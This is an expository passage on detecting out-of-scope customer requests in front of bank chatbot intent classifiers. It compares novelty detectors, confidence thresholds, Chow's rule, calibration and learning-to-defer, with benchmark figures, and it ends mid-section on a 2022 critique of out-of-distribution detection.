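# Sending unfamiliar requests to people: the safety case for a detector in front of an intent classifier

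## How an intent model handles a request it was not built for

An intent model is a classifier that assigns a customer's request to one of a fixed set of purposes, called intents, such as "report a lost card" or "check my balance". Banks, shops and other businesses use intent models in the chat and voice assistants that handle customers' requests before any employee does. Customers do not know which intents the developers included, so some ask for things that no intent covers. The model often assigns those requests to one of its intents anyway, sometimes with high confidence, and the assistant then acts on a purpose the customer never had. One proposed safeguard is a detector, which scores how unfamiliar each request is and flags it for a person when the score passes a threshold.

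### From message to action

Developers define an intent mostly by example. Google Cloud calls these examples training phrases in the documentation for Dialogflow CX, its tool for building assistants, and recommends at least 10 to 20 per intent. From "I want pizza", the software learns to match "Get a pizza" as well. For each incoming message, Dialogflow gives the candidate intents confidence scores between 0 and 1. If the highest score reaches a threshold that the developer controls, Dialogflow matches the message to that intent. Otherwise, it reports no match.

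A match triggers ordinary program code, which might look up a balance, block a card or ask a follow-up question. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a bank assistant whose code receives the most likely intent and up to four alternatives. When two of them score 0.75 and 0.72, the code uses what the bank knows about the customer. It asks a customer with several accounts which one they mean, and gives a customer with only a checking account the balance of that account.

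No employee sees how the model handles these requests, and there are many of them. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes IBM's platform, where more than 10,000 business customers design assistants and each query has to pass through all the language components in 10 milliseconds. The intent classifier in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) serves a system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. At that volume, an error that affects one request in a thousand happens dozens of times a day.

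### Why the probabilities leave no room for "none of these"

Suppose a bank's assistant supports four intents: close an account, check a balance, report a lost card and transfer money. A customer writes, "my mother has died, what happens to her account?", but the bank has no intent for bereavement. The intent model computes a raw score for each of the four intents and turns the scores into probabilities, usually with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. If the message scores 2.0 for closing an account, 0.5 for checking a balance and −1 for each of the other two, softmax converts these into 76%, 17% and just under 4% each. The assistant then starts an account closure that the customer didn't request.

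The division forces the four figures to add up to 100%. Only the differences between the raw scores affect these percentages, so subtracting five from every score leaves them unchanged. A message that fits every intent badly can therefore produce the same 76% as a message that fits one of them well. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a model trained on cats and dogs has to label a photograph of a cactus as one or the other.

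Some classifiers work differently. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) proposes one-versus-all training, in which each class gets its own yes-or-no decision, so an outlier can receive a low probability for every known class. Qian and colleagues mention in a footnote that the confidences from IBM's intent classifier do not add up to one. These designs allow low scores for every intent but do not guarantee them. The bereavement message resembles a request to close an account, so a yes-or-no classifier for that intent may well score it highly too.

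A threshold on the top probability, like Dialogflow's, helps when the model spreads probability over several intents, but not when it gives most of the probability to one wrong intent. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) show that a few generic words can be enough to cause the second problem. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on some credit-card intents and kept others back as out-of-scope requests. Then they hid the words that the two groups shared, such as "credit" and "score". This reduced one customer's request to improve a credit score to little more than "to make my" something "better". With a confidence of 0.86, the model classified it as a request to change a credit limit.

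Low confidence is also ambiguous. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a customer asks to talk to an agent about a retirement account, and the model splits the probability between two intents that the assistant supports.

The obvious fix is to add a "none of these" class, and vendors do. Microsoft requires a *None intent* in every project and advises developers of a flight-booking assistant to add "I want to buy a book" to it, so that the phrase is not matched to the intent for booking a flight. Dialogflow has a similar class for negative examples. Such a class works for phrases that a developer foresaw and for others like them, but it can also block requests that the assistant should handle. Google Cloud warns that the entry "international calling", which a developer might add to protect a travel intent, will also keep that phrase from matching an intent about international calls. The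 class is also unlikely to have included the message about the dead mother, because a bank that had foreseen that message would presumably have built an intent for it.

### Unfamiliar, out of scope, near and far

An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, request is unlike the data used to train the intent model. An out-of-scope request is one that no supported intent covers. "My plastic's gone walkabout" is probably unfamiliar to a bank's assistant, but it is in scope because the customer has lost a card. The query "what is the cashback rate for my credit card" uses familiar banking words, but it is out of scope for an assistant that can only report a rewards balance. In *Agentic Clustering*, Löwe and Silcock (2026) gave this query to a classifier built on a language model, which filed it under the rewards balance. A detector measures unfamiliarity, but the harm in the bereavement case comes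 from the request being out of scope, so the detector is useful only to the extent that the two overlap.

Out-of-scope requests also differ in how close they are to the supported intents. A near request is similar in meaning to a supported intent, as the bereavement message is to account closure. A far request is about another subject, such as "restart my newspaper delivery for monday" sent to a bank. According to Qian and colleagues, the unsupported requests that businesses receive often belong to the same domain as the supported ones, and these are harder to detect.

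Recent tests therefore separate unfamiliar requests by how far they are from the supported intents. *OpenAutoNLU* (Arshinov, Boriskin et al., 2026) uses four grades, from close requests in the same category as a supported intent to strings of random letters. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tests far, near and reworded requests as separate conditions. A detector's score on "unfamiliar requests" means little unless the reader knows what mix of these requests the test used.

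A request can be reworded without changing its meaning, so rewording needs separate treatment. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes background shift, a change in style or setting that does not affect the correct label, from semantic shift, a change in the meaning that the label depends on. "Pls shut my acct thx" is a closure request in new wording. "I want to close my late mother's account" keeps nearly all the usual wording but means something different, because the writer does not own the account.

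Classifiers often remain accurate under background shift, but not always. In the same study, a model trained to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews scored 93.8% on film reviews and 94.4% on reviews of businesses. But a model that classified whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on sentences from a different source. A detector that reacts to wording will therefore send people many requests that the intent model would have got right, as well as some it would have got wrong.

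### CLINC150 and the first measurements

Most early datasets for intent models supplied a correct intent for every query, so researchers could not use them to measure how a model handles a query that fits none of its intents. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* with a dataset of 23,700 queries, now called CLINC150. Crowd workers wrote the questions and commands, phrasing them as they would for an assistant. In total, 22,500 of the queries cover 150 intents in ten domains, including banking and credit cards.

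The other 1,200 queries are out of scope. Workers wrote some of them by mistake, when a query meant for one of the 150 intents matched none. To collect the rest, the researchers wrote prompts meant to fall outside those intents, using topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, and took at most four queries from each prompt to keep the set varied. Only about 69% of the queries from these prompts were out of scope. The researchers had to check each one against all 150 intents, which is part of why such data is scarce.

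They then measured accuracy on supported requests and recall on out-of-scope ones. Recall here is the share of out-of-scope requests that the system flags. A miss is an out-of-scope request that the system assigns to an intent.

| System in 2019 | How it flags out-of-scope requests | Accuracy on supported requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | a 151st intent | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT | threshold on the top probability | 96.2% | 52.3% |
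| BERT | separate in-or-out classifier first | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| DialogFlow | a 151st intent | 91.7% | 14.0% |
| Rasa | a 151st intent, with more out-of-scope examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |

BERT, a pretrained language model, got 3% to 6% of supported requests wrong, depending on the method, and missed 47% to 60% of out-of-scope ones. The highest catch rate for out-of-scope requests in the study was 66.0%, which the Rasa toolkit reached after training on 250 out-of-scope examples instead of the standard 100. The separate in-or-out classifier, an early form of the detector-first arrangement, did worse than a plain threshold, though it had only 250 out-of-scope and 1,000 supported requests to learn from.

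The opposite error, flagging a supported request, matters more when every flag goes to an employee, because the false-alarm rate (the share of supported requests that the detector flags) then determines how much work staff have. Larson and colleagues gave this error less weight because the customer only sees a message asking them to try again. Löwe and Silcock's run on CLINC150 provides counts of both errors. In that run, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted 5,500 queries into categories or "out of scope", which counts as a flag here.

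| CLINC150 queries, 2026 | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 891 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Supported | 96 | 4,404 | 4,500 |

GPT-5-mini caught 891 of 1,000 out-of-scope requests (89.1%) and wrongly flagged 96 of 4,500 in-scope requests (2.1%). These results are much better than those from 2019, but the comparison is loose because GPT-5-mini used descriptions that other language models had written after reading samples of the same queries, rather than the original list of 150 intents. Some of the errors also come from wrong labels in the dataset. "Give me the weather forecast for today" is labeled out of scope even though CLINC150 has a weather intent, and three messages about a lost school report card are labeled as being about a lost bank card.

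Both rates describe a single threshold. To compare detectors across all thresholds, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar request scores higher than a random familiar one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* tested detectors on telling business reviews from film reviews. The classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 0.575, while a score based on how improbable the text was under a language model had one of 0.987. A bank cannot tell from either figure how many misses it would have at the threshold it uses.

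CLINC150 remains a standard test. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) use it in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, alongside BANKING77, a set of bank customers' queries with 77 intents. Most of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries are far from banking, though. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 of them and found four about banking and none about credit cards.

The results on BANKING77 were less reassuring. Arshinov and colleagues' software had an F1 score of about 0.91 on supported intents and between 0.36 and 0.43 on unfamiliar requests. F1 combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. Part of the gap arises because the test had only about as many unfamiliar requests as one large intent, so a modest number of false alarms among ordinary requests can outnumber the correct flags. But a real assistant may face the same imbalance.

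Figures like these can serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Here, the setting would be the bank's own customers and their messages, which no public dataset contains.

Businesses have a reason to flag few requests. Qian and colleagues report that companies judge their assistants by containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a handover to a person. By that measure, referring the bereaved customer to an employee counts as a failure, while closing the account by mistake may count as a success. Designers disagree about what should happen to a request before the assistant acts on the intent model's answer. Some would first check whether the request is familiar. Others would check whether the intent model is likely to be wrong, or give the doubtful request to a language model before any employee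 sees it.

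## The case for a separate detector in front of the intent model

The bank's intent model can only assign one of its four intents, and none of them fits the message about the dead mother, so any label it assigns will be wrong. More training on the same four intents would not help. On this view, a separate component should check whether a request belongs to the assistant at all before the intent model's output can trigger an action.

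The detector's two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. A false alarm means the customer answers an extra question or waits for an employee, while a miss means the assistant carries out a task the customer never wanted. Yilmaz and Toraman (2022) give this in *D2U* as a reason to care more about the catch rate than about the share of flags that are correct.

The obvious alternative to a separate detector is the "none of these" class from section 1, also called "no intent". Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*, tested this at Dialpad, a maker of contact-centre software, using decision models, which take a question and a list of allowed answers and return a probability for each answer. Eight of the nine models chose "no intent" for only 6% to 27% of the requests that called for it. One of them, JEV, classified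 92% of the supported requests correctly. But it made 14 errors with a confidence of 0.9 or more, 12 of which were giving an intent to a request that had none.

The ninth model, Google's Gemini-Decision-1, caught 87% of the "no intent" requests. The test requests were synthetic, so these rates may not hold for real customers, but the result shows that one model can both sort supported requests and reject the rest. The case for a separate detector is therefore practical. Most of the models that sorted supported requests well were poor at rejecting unsupported ones, and a bank can test a separate detector, or change its threshold, without retraining the intent model.

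The argument also holds if the detector runs at the same time as the intent model rather than in front of it, as long as the program waits for both before it does anything with the customer's account.

### One request, step by step

When the message about the dead mother arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The encoder is a neural network that tends to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, such as "close my account" and "shut down my account".

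The detector then reduces the message to a single score. It may compare the message's embedding with those of the bank's training phrases, or use figures the intent model has already calculated.

Developers usually set the detector's threshold using only familiar requests, since they seldom have a good sample of unfamiliar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), for example, the threshold is typically the value that lets 95% of familiar examples through. This keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5% as long as customers keep writing as they did before, but the bank can't tell from it what share of unfamiliar requests the detector will catch.

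If the score stays below the threshold, the intent model's answer goes to the program code as usual. If the score passes it, the assistant has three options:

- It can ask a clarifying question, which suits short or garbled messages.
- It can refuse, which suits far requests such as the one about a newspaper delivery, because no employee of the bank could help with that either.
- It can hand the conversation over to a person, which suits near requests, where the bank does offer the service but the assistant does not.

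A clarifying question can also fail by offering only wrong answers, as when the assistant asks the bereaved customer to choose between closing an account and checking a balance. Qian and colleagues warn about such menus, which IBM's customers use to keep conversations away from employees. The menu needs a "something else" option that leads to a person.

### Four ways to score a request

Two of the common scores use the intent model's raw scores, one for each intent. Call them f₁ to f_K, where K is the number of intents. The maximum softmax probability is the confidence that section 1 described:

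MSP = max(e^fᵢ) / (e^f₁ + … + e^f_K)

The energy score keeps only the denominator:

E = −log(e^f₁ + … + e^f_K)

Low energy means that at least one raw score is high. The logarithm of the MSP equals the highest raw score plus the energy, so the MSP discards the overall height of the raw scores, which the energy keeps. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with an image classifier trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. A familiar picture and a picture of a house number had nearly the same softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) repeats the derivation for intent classifiers.

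The other two scores measure distance between embeddings. For the Mahalanobis distance, the developer calculates the average embedding μ_c of each intent's training phrases, and a matrix Σ that records how widely phrases spread around those averages in each direction. For a request with embedding h, the score is:

M = the smallest value, over all intents c, of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Dividing by the spread means that a request can stray a long way in a direction where ordinary requests vary a lot, but only a little where they hardly vary. The score assumes that each intent's phrases form a roughly bell-shaped cloud. The nearest-neighbour distance needs no such assumption. It scales every embedding to length 1 and measures how far the request, z, is from its k-th closest training phrase, z_k:

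D = ‖z − z_k‖

The table shows all four scores for three messages, using invented figures for the bank's four intents. For the Mahalanobis distance, each embedding has two numbers, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The three messages differ from the average closure request, which is the closest average to each of them, by (2, 0), (1, 1) and (4, 2). The nearest-neighbour distance uses k = 1.

| | Flag if | "Close my account and tell me what's left in it" | "My mother has died, what happens to her account?" | "Restart my newspaper delivery for monday" |
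|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | – | 7, 5.5, 4, 4 | 2, 0.5, −1, −1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | below 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Energy | above −4 | −7.28 | −2.28 | −1.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | above 6 | 1.00 | 4.25 | 20.00 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | above 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

All four scores flag the newspaper request. The softmax probability is the same for the first two messages, because each raw score for the bereavement message is exactly five lower than the corresponding score for the first. The bereavement message has the larger Mahalanobis distance, but it is still below the threshold. In plain distance, it is closer to the average than the first message (1.4 against 2). Only the energy score flags the bereavement message, and only because its raw scores are low. If the word "account" had raised them to the level of the first message's, the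 energy score would have missed it too.

### Reusing the intent model's features or reading the text afresh

Energy and softmax scores come from the intent model. In many designs the Mahalanobis distance does too, because it is computed on embeddings from the intent model's hidden layers. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU*, sum the distance over several of those layers. These scores take little extra compute because the intent model has already processed the text. The alternative is to process the text separately with a second encoder that was never trained on the bank's intents.

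A detector that reuses the intent model's features cannot detect differences that those features leave out. In training, the intent model keeps whatever helps it tell the four intents apart. Whether the writer owns the account does not help with this, so the model may discard that information. A closure request from the owner and one from a bereaved daughter can therefore have almost the same features, and no formula applied to those features will separate them.

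In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show that scores based on a classifier's own features or uncertainty can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance on its features separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. They also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With the threshold set to let 95% of familiar pairs through, scores based on the model's uncertainty missed more than 92% of the pairs from a dataset that matches questions with answers.

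For text, the best evidence for a second encoder comes from *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023), which compared RoBERTa as released with versions trained further on the classification task. In one test, the models had to distinguish familiar newsgroup posts from the assistant queries in CLINC150, again letting 95% of the familiar texts through. The released model missed none of the CLINC150 queries, while one trained further in the standard way missed 19% to 25%, depending on the distance used. The released model keeps each subject in its own cluster. Further training splits the familiar cluster into one cluster per class, and unfamiliar texts end up in the gaps between them.

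But those were far requests. When Uppaal and colleagues used news stories for both the familiar and unfamiliar examples, so that only the topics differed, the order reversed. With nearest-neighbour distance, the original RoBERTa missed 85% of the stories on new topics and the trained version missed 47%. The original model grouped the stories together because they were all news. A bank has the same problem, since all its near requests are about banking.

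The original model is also very sensitive to style, which leads to the needless flags described in section 1. Its Mahalanobis distance separated long film reviews from short ones with an AUROC of 0.996.

So neither design is better in every case, and some developers combine them. *BED* (Owen, Ahmed and Kumar, 2023), from the chatbot company Yellow.ai, trains a separate encoder to place requests with the same intent close together, then compares each new request with the training phrases. It outperformed the other detectors on all four datasets, one of which held about 4,000 insurance requests from the company's own work. But the encoder learns from the same labelled phrases as the intent model, so if somebody has filed "close my late father's account" under ordinary closures, both will learn the mistake.

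### Artificial requests and the "none of these" class

A detector could also learn from examples of out-of-scope requests, if the bank had enough of them. Shen and colleagues doubt that anyone can collect a representative set, because people can combine words in endless ways and any selection will favour some kinds of request. Several research groups generate artificial examples instead.

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, use two kinds. The easy ones are sentences from public datasets that have nothing to do with the assistant, such as quiz-style questions. The hard ones are not sentences at all. The program takes the embeddings of two requests with different intents, h₁ and h₂, and mixes them:

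h = θh₁ + (1 − θ)h₂, with θ drawn at random between 0 and 1

The program labels the resulting point, which lies between "close my account" and "what's my balance", as out of scope. A classifier then learns the K real intents plus one extra class for all the artificial examples, and needs no threshold.

The researchers tested this on BANKING77 by training on some of the intents and treating the rest as out of scope. With a quarter of the intents known, the method classified 74% of requests correctly, against 58% for the best alternative. With three quarters known, it classified 81% correctly, against 79%. The mixed examples helped more than the public sentences.

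Mixing teaches the classifier to reject the region between the two intents, but a message such as "close my account and tell me what's left in it" probably falls there too. The classifier may also miss the bereavement message, which may lie well inside the closure cluster, where mixing two intents is unlikely to put an example.

*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) trains on artificial examples while keeping its encoders fixed. It reports an F1 score of 96.6% for unknown requests on BANKING77 with a quarter of the intents known. But 3,520 of the 4,280 test requests were unknown, so a program that flagged every request would have scored 90%. Of the unknown requests, 1,200 were CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, most of which are far from banking.

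A "none of these" class built from real examples has the opposite problem, in that it learns the examples too closely. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The classifier put bottles and cans into the extra class, because they resemble cups, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The researchers also tested outlier exposure, which adds no extra class and instead trains the classifier to give low-confidence answers on unrelated examples. Detection improved on most tests, but accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. For a bank, the equivalent would be an intent model that misclassifies familiar requests more often when customers phrase them unusually.

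### IBM's detector

The best-documented detector in commercial use is the one Qian and colleagues described in 2023 for IBM's assistant platform. The platform ran more than 100,000 separate models, and most of the people who built them were not machine-learning experts. They worked by trial and error, so the detector had to retrain within a minute of each change.

IBM chose a nearest-neighbour design. For each training phrase, the software stores a blend of the phrase's own embedding and the average embedding of its intent. For each request, it finds the closest stored phrase and measures the cosine distance, which is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and grows as they diverge. If the closest phrase is an out-of-scope example supplied by the builder, the software adds a constant to the distance.

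Unlike the detector in the basic proposal, IBM's does not block requests by itself. It uses the distance to reduce the intent model's confidence:

final confidence = (1 − f(distance)) × confidence

For distances of 0.5 or more, f is the distance itself. Below that, f falls along an S-shaped curve, so requests close to a training phrase lose very little confidence. The assistant treats a request as out of scope if its final confidence is under 0.2. With a moderately steep curve, the bereavement message in the table above, at a cosine distance of 0.18, would drop from 0.76 to about 0.73 and stay in scope. The newspaper request, at 0.72, would drop from 0.48 to 0.13 and be out of scope.

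The 0.2 is IBM's default, and Qian and colleagues expected only a small fraction of builders to change it. IBM had therefore in effect decided how cautious most assistants would be.

They compared the design with three others on a collection of public datasets. Every method did much worse on HINT3, a part of the collection that represents the uneven data of real businesses.

| Method | Supported requests correct | Catch rate | Catch rate on HINT3 |
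|---|---|---|---|
| Separate in-or-out classifier as a gate | 86.9% | 74.2% | 38.4% |
| Extra "none of these" class | 90.4% | 64.8% | 41.2% |
| Threshold on the top confidence | 85.9% | 65.2% | 43.7% |
| IBM's discounted confidence | 86.4% | 79.3% | 54.9% |

The strict gate beat a plain threshold on the whole collection but did worse on HINT3. Using the detector's score to adjust the confidence caught more out-of-scope requests than either. These results are evidence against letting the detector decide alone, at least with IBM's components.

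Near requests mattered particularly because IBM's customers expect an assistant to recognise related topics that it doesn't support. To create near requests for testing, the researchers took some intents out of each dataset and relabelled their requests as out of scope. The extra class caught 92.8% of these, and IBM's method caught 80.8%. On far requests, the extra class caught only 32.7%, while IBM's method caught 71.4%.

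A bank should expect worse results on near requests than these figures show. The training data included requests from the removed intents as out-of-scope examples, so both methods had been trained on the kinds of near request used in the test. To get the same advantage, a bank would need to have labelled bereavement messages, for example, in advance. The far requests were mostly new to the software, so they are the better guide to how it handles requests nobody foresaw.

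Before showing the new detector to customers, IBM ran it for months on a random 10% of live traffic. For more than 85% of the requests, the top confidence score changed by less than 10%. Businesses had written rules that depended on those scores, such as when to ask a follow-up question, so a large shift would have broken their assistants. The comparison measured disruption to existing assistants, not how many out-of-scope requests the detector caught.

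According to Qian and colleagues, businesses want a quick handover when a request is out of scope, but every unnecessary handover makes the assistant less valuable to them. Nobody can measure containment before launch, and the best available estimate is accuracy on supported requests. A business that chose by that accuracy would pick the extra class, which scored 90.4% but had the lowest catch rate in the table.

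### What deployed systems have done since

Some vendors still rely on examples of what to reject. Cognigy's *Reject Intent* stops its software from matching irrelevant messages to an intent, but according to the documentation, it may work poorly on complex or varied off-topic messages. Li and colleagues found the same weakness with hamsters and mice.

Alibaba's customer-service system monitors the whole conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an AI that identifies the customer's problem, asks follow-up questions and applies standard procedures, while other algorithms check for frustration and for signs that the conversation has moved outside the kinds of issue the AI may handle. An employee who steps in is responsible for the rest of the chat. Monitoring the whole conversation can catch a case that a check on the first message would miss, such as a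 customer who asks for a balance and only then mentions that the account holder has died.

### From flagged requests to new intents

Each flag also records a request that the assistant could not confidently match to an intent. If the bank stores the message, its embedding, its score and what the employee did next, it can group similar messages and have someone read them. Requests that the assistant already supports, but in unfamiliar wording, can usually become new training phrases for the existing intent. A recurring request, such as forty messages about dead relatives in one week, may need a new intent, or at least a rule that sends those customers directly to the bereavement team. Employees can keep handling one-off requests.

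IBM (2020) recommended a cycle of this kind to businesses with live assistants: measure the assistant's performance, find out what it fails to cover, update the training data, then test and redeploy it. ServiceNow's *Irrelevance detection in NLU* describes a more direct method, in which staff mark messages in the chat log as "not relevant" and the software adds them to the training data. These messages take precedence over the training phrases of real intents. If an employee marks a bereavement message as irrelevant because no intent exists for it yet, the mark will conflict with that intent when the bank adds it, so ServiceNow provides a screen for reviewing conflicts.

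When developers add an intent, they also have to update the detector. They have to store the new phrases, recalculate the averages and spreads, and recheck the threshold. Otherwise, the detector will keep flagging requests that the assistant can now handle.

The log of flags leaves out the unfamiliar requests that the detector missed. If the detector lets most bereavement messages through as account closures, only a few will appear in the log, and the topic will look rare. Near requests, which resemble familiar ones, are the most likely to be missed because they score as familiar. To find them, the bank also has to read a random sample of the requests that the detector let through and check what customers did afterwards, such as calling to reopen an account they had never asked to close.

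## The case for escalating likely errors, familiar or not

A random sample of the requests that a detector lets through would contain both out-of-scope requests it missed and supported requests that the intent model misclassified. In *Risk-Calibrated Intent Routing for Conversational AI via Signed Lexical Evidence*, Cheng, Yang and Lin (2026) trained a small intent classifier on three public datasets and tested it on supported requests. It misclassified 8.0% of them on BANKING77, 5.1% on CLINC150 and 9.6% on HWU64, a set of requests to a general assistant.

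Suppose a bank receives 10,000 requests a day and 200 of them are out of scope. At the BANKING77 error rate, the intent model would also misclassify about 780 of the 9,800 supported requests. A detector that caught all 200 would prevent only a fifth of the roughly 980 errors. The detector might also flag oddly worded requests that the intent model gets right (see section 1).

On this view, the assistant should hand over the requests it is likely to get wrong, whether or not they look familiar, because customers are harmed when it takes a wrong action. A detector that selects requests for being unfamiliar therefore uses the wrong criterion.

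### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong action costs the bank L and a handover costs γ. If the intent model's answer has a probability p of being wrong, acting on it costs pL on average, while handing over costs γ. The bank should therefore hand over when pL is greater than γ, or:

p > γ / L

This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper by C. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections. If closing an account by mistake costs £60 and a handover costs £6, the ratio is 0.1, and an employee should see any closure request with more than a 10% chance of being misclassified. If showing an unwanted balance costs £8, the ratio is 0.75, and the assistant should go ahead unless the chance of misclassification is above 75%. A detector with one threshold for all messages does not account for this difference between actions.

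The rule assumes that the employee always gets the request right. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) drops that assumption for language-model agents that can pass a task to a stronger model. If the helper is right with probability q, handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L. If the assistant is right with probability b, acting costs (1 − b)L. Handing over is cheaper when:

b < q − γ / L

When q = 1, this reduces to Chow's rule. If the bank's employees are right 95% of the time, the assistant should hand over an account closure when its confidence is below 85%, rather than 90%.

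### Calibration

Both formulas need a probability, but an intent model only provides a confidence score. The model is calibrated if the two match, meaning it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Neural networks are often miscalibrated. A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by the same number before the softmax. The developer picks the number that best matches confidence to accuracy on a labelled sample. Dividing by 2 would reduce the model's confidence on the message about the dead mother from 76% to 52%.

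In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) prove that no score is better than confidence for choosing what to hand over, provided that the confidence is correct for every individual input. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best test for choosing between two hypotheses, in this case that the model's answer is right or that it is wrong. The test uses the ratio p_c(x) / p_w(x), where p_c(x) is how probable the input is among those the model answers correctly and p_w(x) is how probable it is among those the model gets wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the answer is right rises with this ratio, so ranking requests by correct confidence puts them in the same order as ranking them by the ratio.

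The condition is much stronger than ordinary calibration. A model that gave every request a confidence of 92%, and was right 92% of the time, would be calibrated on average, but its confidence scores wouldn't help decide which requests to send to a person.

Shaikh proves that the extra loss from an imperfect handover rule depends on how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones. The worst errors are the confident ones, since the assistant acts on them without asking anyone. Shaikh concludes that improving calibration matters more than refining the rule.

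### Error rate against share handled

A bank that can't put a price on errors can choose a tolerable error rate instead. This approach is known as selective classification. For a confidence threshold τ and N test requests, *GLiDE* (2026) defines two quantities:

coverage = (requests with confidence of at least τ) / N

selective risk = (wrong answers among those requests) / (requests with confidence of at least τ)

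Raising τ lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. The bank can plot risk against coverage and choose a point on the curve.

Cheng and colleagues measured several such points. Their confidence score starts with the gap between the classifier's two highest raw scores. A second classifier, which uses only words and short runs of letters, then raises or lowers the confidence score. If the first classifier chose "declined payment" but the message contains the word "fee", the second may favour another intent, which lowers the confidence score without changing the answer.

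| Error target | BANKING77 | CLINC150 | HWU64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% handled, 8.0% wrong | 100% handled, 5.1% wrong | 100% handled, 9.6% wrong |
| 5% | 89.6% handled, 2.7% wrong | 99.7% handled, 4.9% wrong | 84.3% handled, 2.7% wrong |
| 2% | 72.8% handled, 1.0% wrong | 92.9% handled, 1.8% wrong | 62.9% handled, 0.8% wrong |

On BANKING77, handing over about one request in ten reduced the error rate among the rest by two thirds, which implies that the classifier had misclassified slightly more than half of the requests handed over. At the 2% target, it had misclassified only about a quarter of them, so employees would spend most of their time on requests it had got right.

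The error rates are below the targets because Cheng and colleagues set each threshold using a cautious upper bound from 2,000 to 3,000 labelled requests. To meet the 2% target, a threshold had to accept at least 343 requests, even if none was wrong. The bound also relies on future requests coming from the same source as the labelled ones.

### Learning to defer

Shaikh's formula uses the same q for every request, but employees find some requests easier than others. Learning to defer estimates how likely the employee is to be right on each request, as well as how likely the assistant is. If q(x) and b(x) are those two probabilities for request x, the assistant hands over when:

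q(x) − b(x) > γ / L

Suppose a customer writes "card thing again", and the intent model has a 40% chance of choosing correctly while an employee has a 45% chance. Chow's rule would send the message to the employee because the model is unsure. Learning to defer, with a ratio of 0.1, would not, because the employee is only five percentage points more likely to choose correctly. A clarifying question would probably help more. For the message about the dead mother, the employee's advantage is large.

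Many of these methods train the classifier and the handover rule together. The classifier can then give up some accuracy on requests that employees handle well and improve on the others. But the bank needs records of employees' answers to a broad range of requests, including ones the assistant would normally handle itself, and it needs to know which answers were right. New staff or procedures can also make the records out of date.

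*LoMASA* (2026), which describes an assistant for preparing sales quotes, uses a simpler version without this training. It sets thresholds on calibrated confidence to meet a target error rate, and a person is the last stage. This works only if people do better than the earlier stages on the requests that reach them, which is a separate empirical question.

### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

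In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) use image classifiers to argue against novelty detection. They call an input "out of model scope" if the model misclassifies it, and "out of distribution" if it comes from a different source than the training data. "Out of model scope" is easy to confuse with "out of scope", which describes a request that no intent covers. If the intent model misreads a request to report a lost card, the request is out of model scope even though an intent covers it.

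Novelty is also harder to define than error. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in three steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It isn't obvious which step made the photographs unfamiliar. A detector that flagged every photograph at the first step would reject about four correct answers for every error.

The main experiment paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three had blurred, brightened or pixelated pictures, and three had pictures altered to fool the classifier. With two neural networks, this made 54 scenarios. The researchers then used the known labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would have caught.

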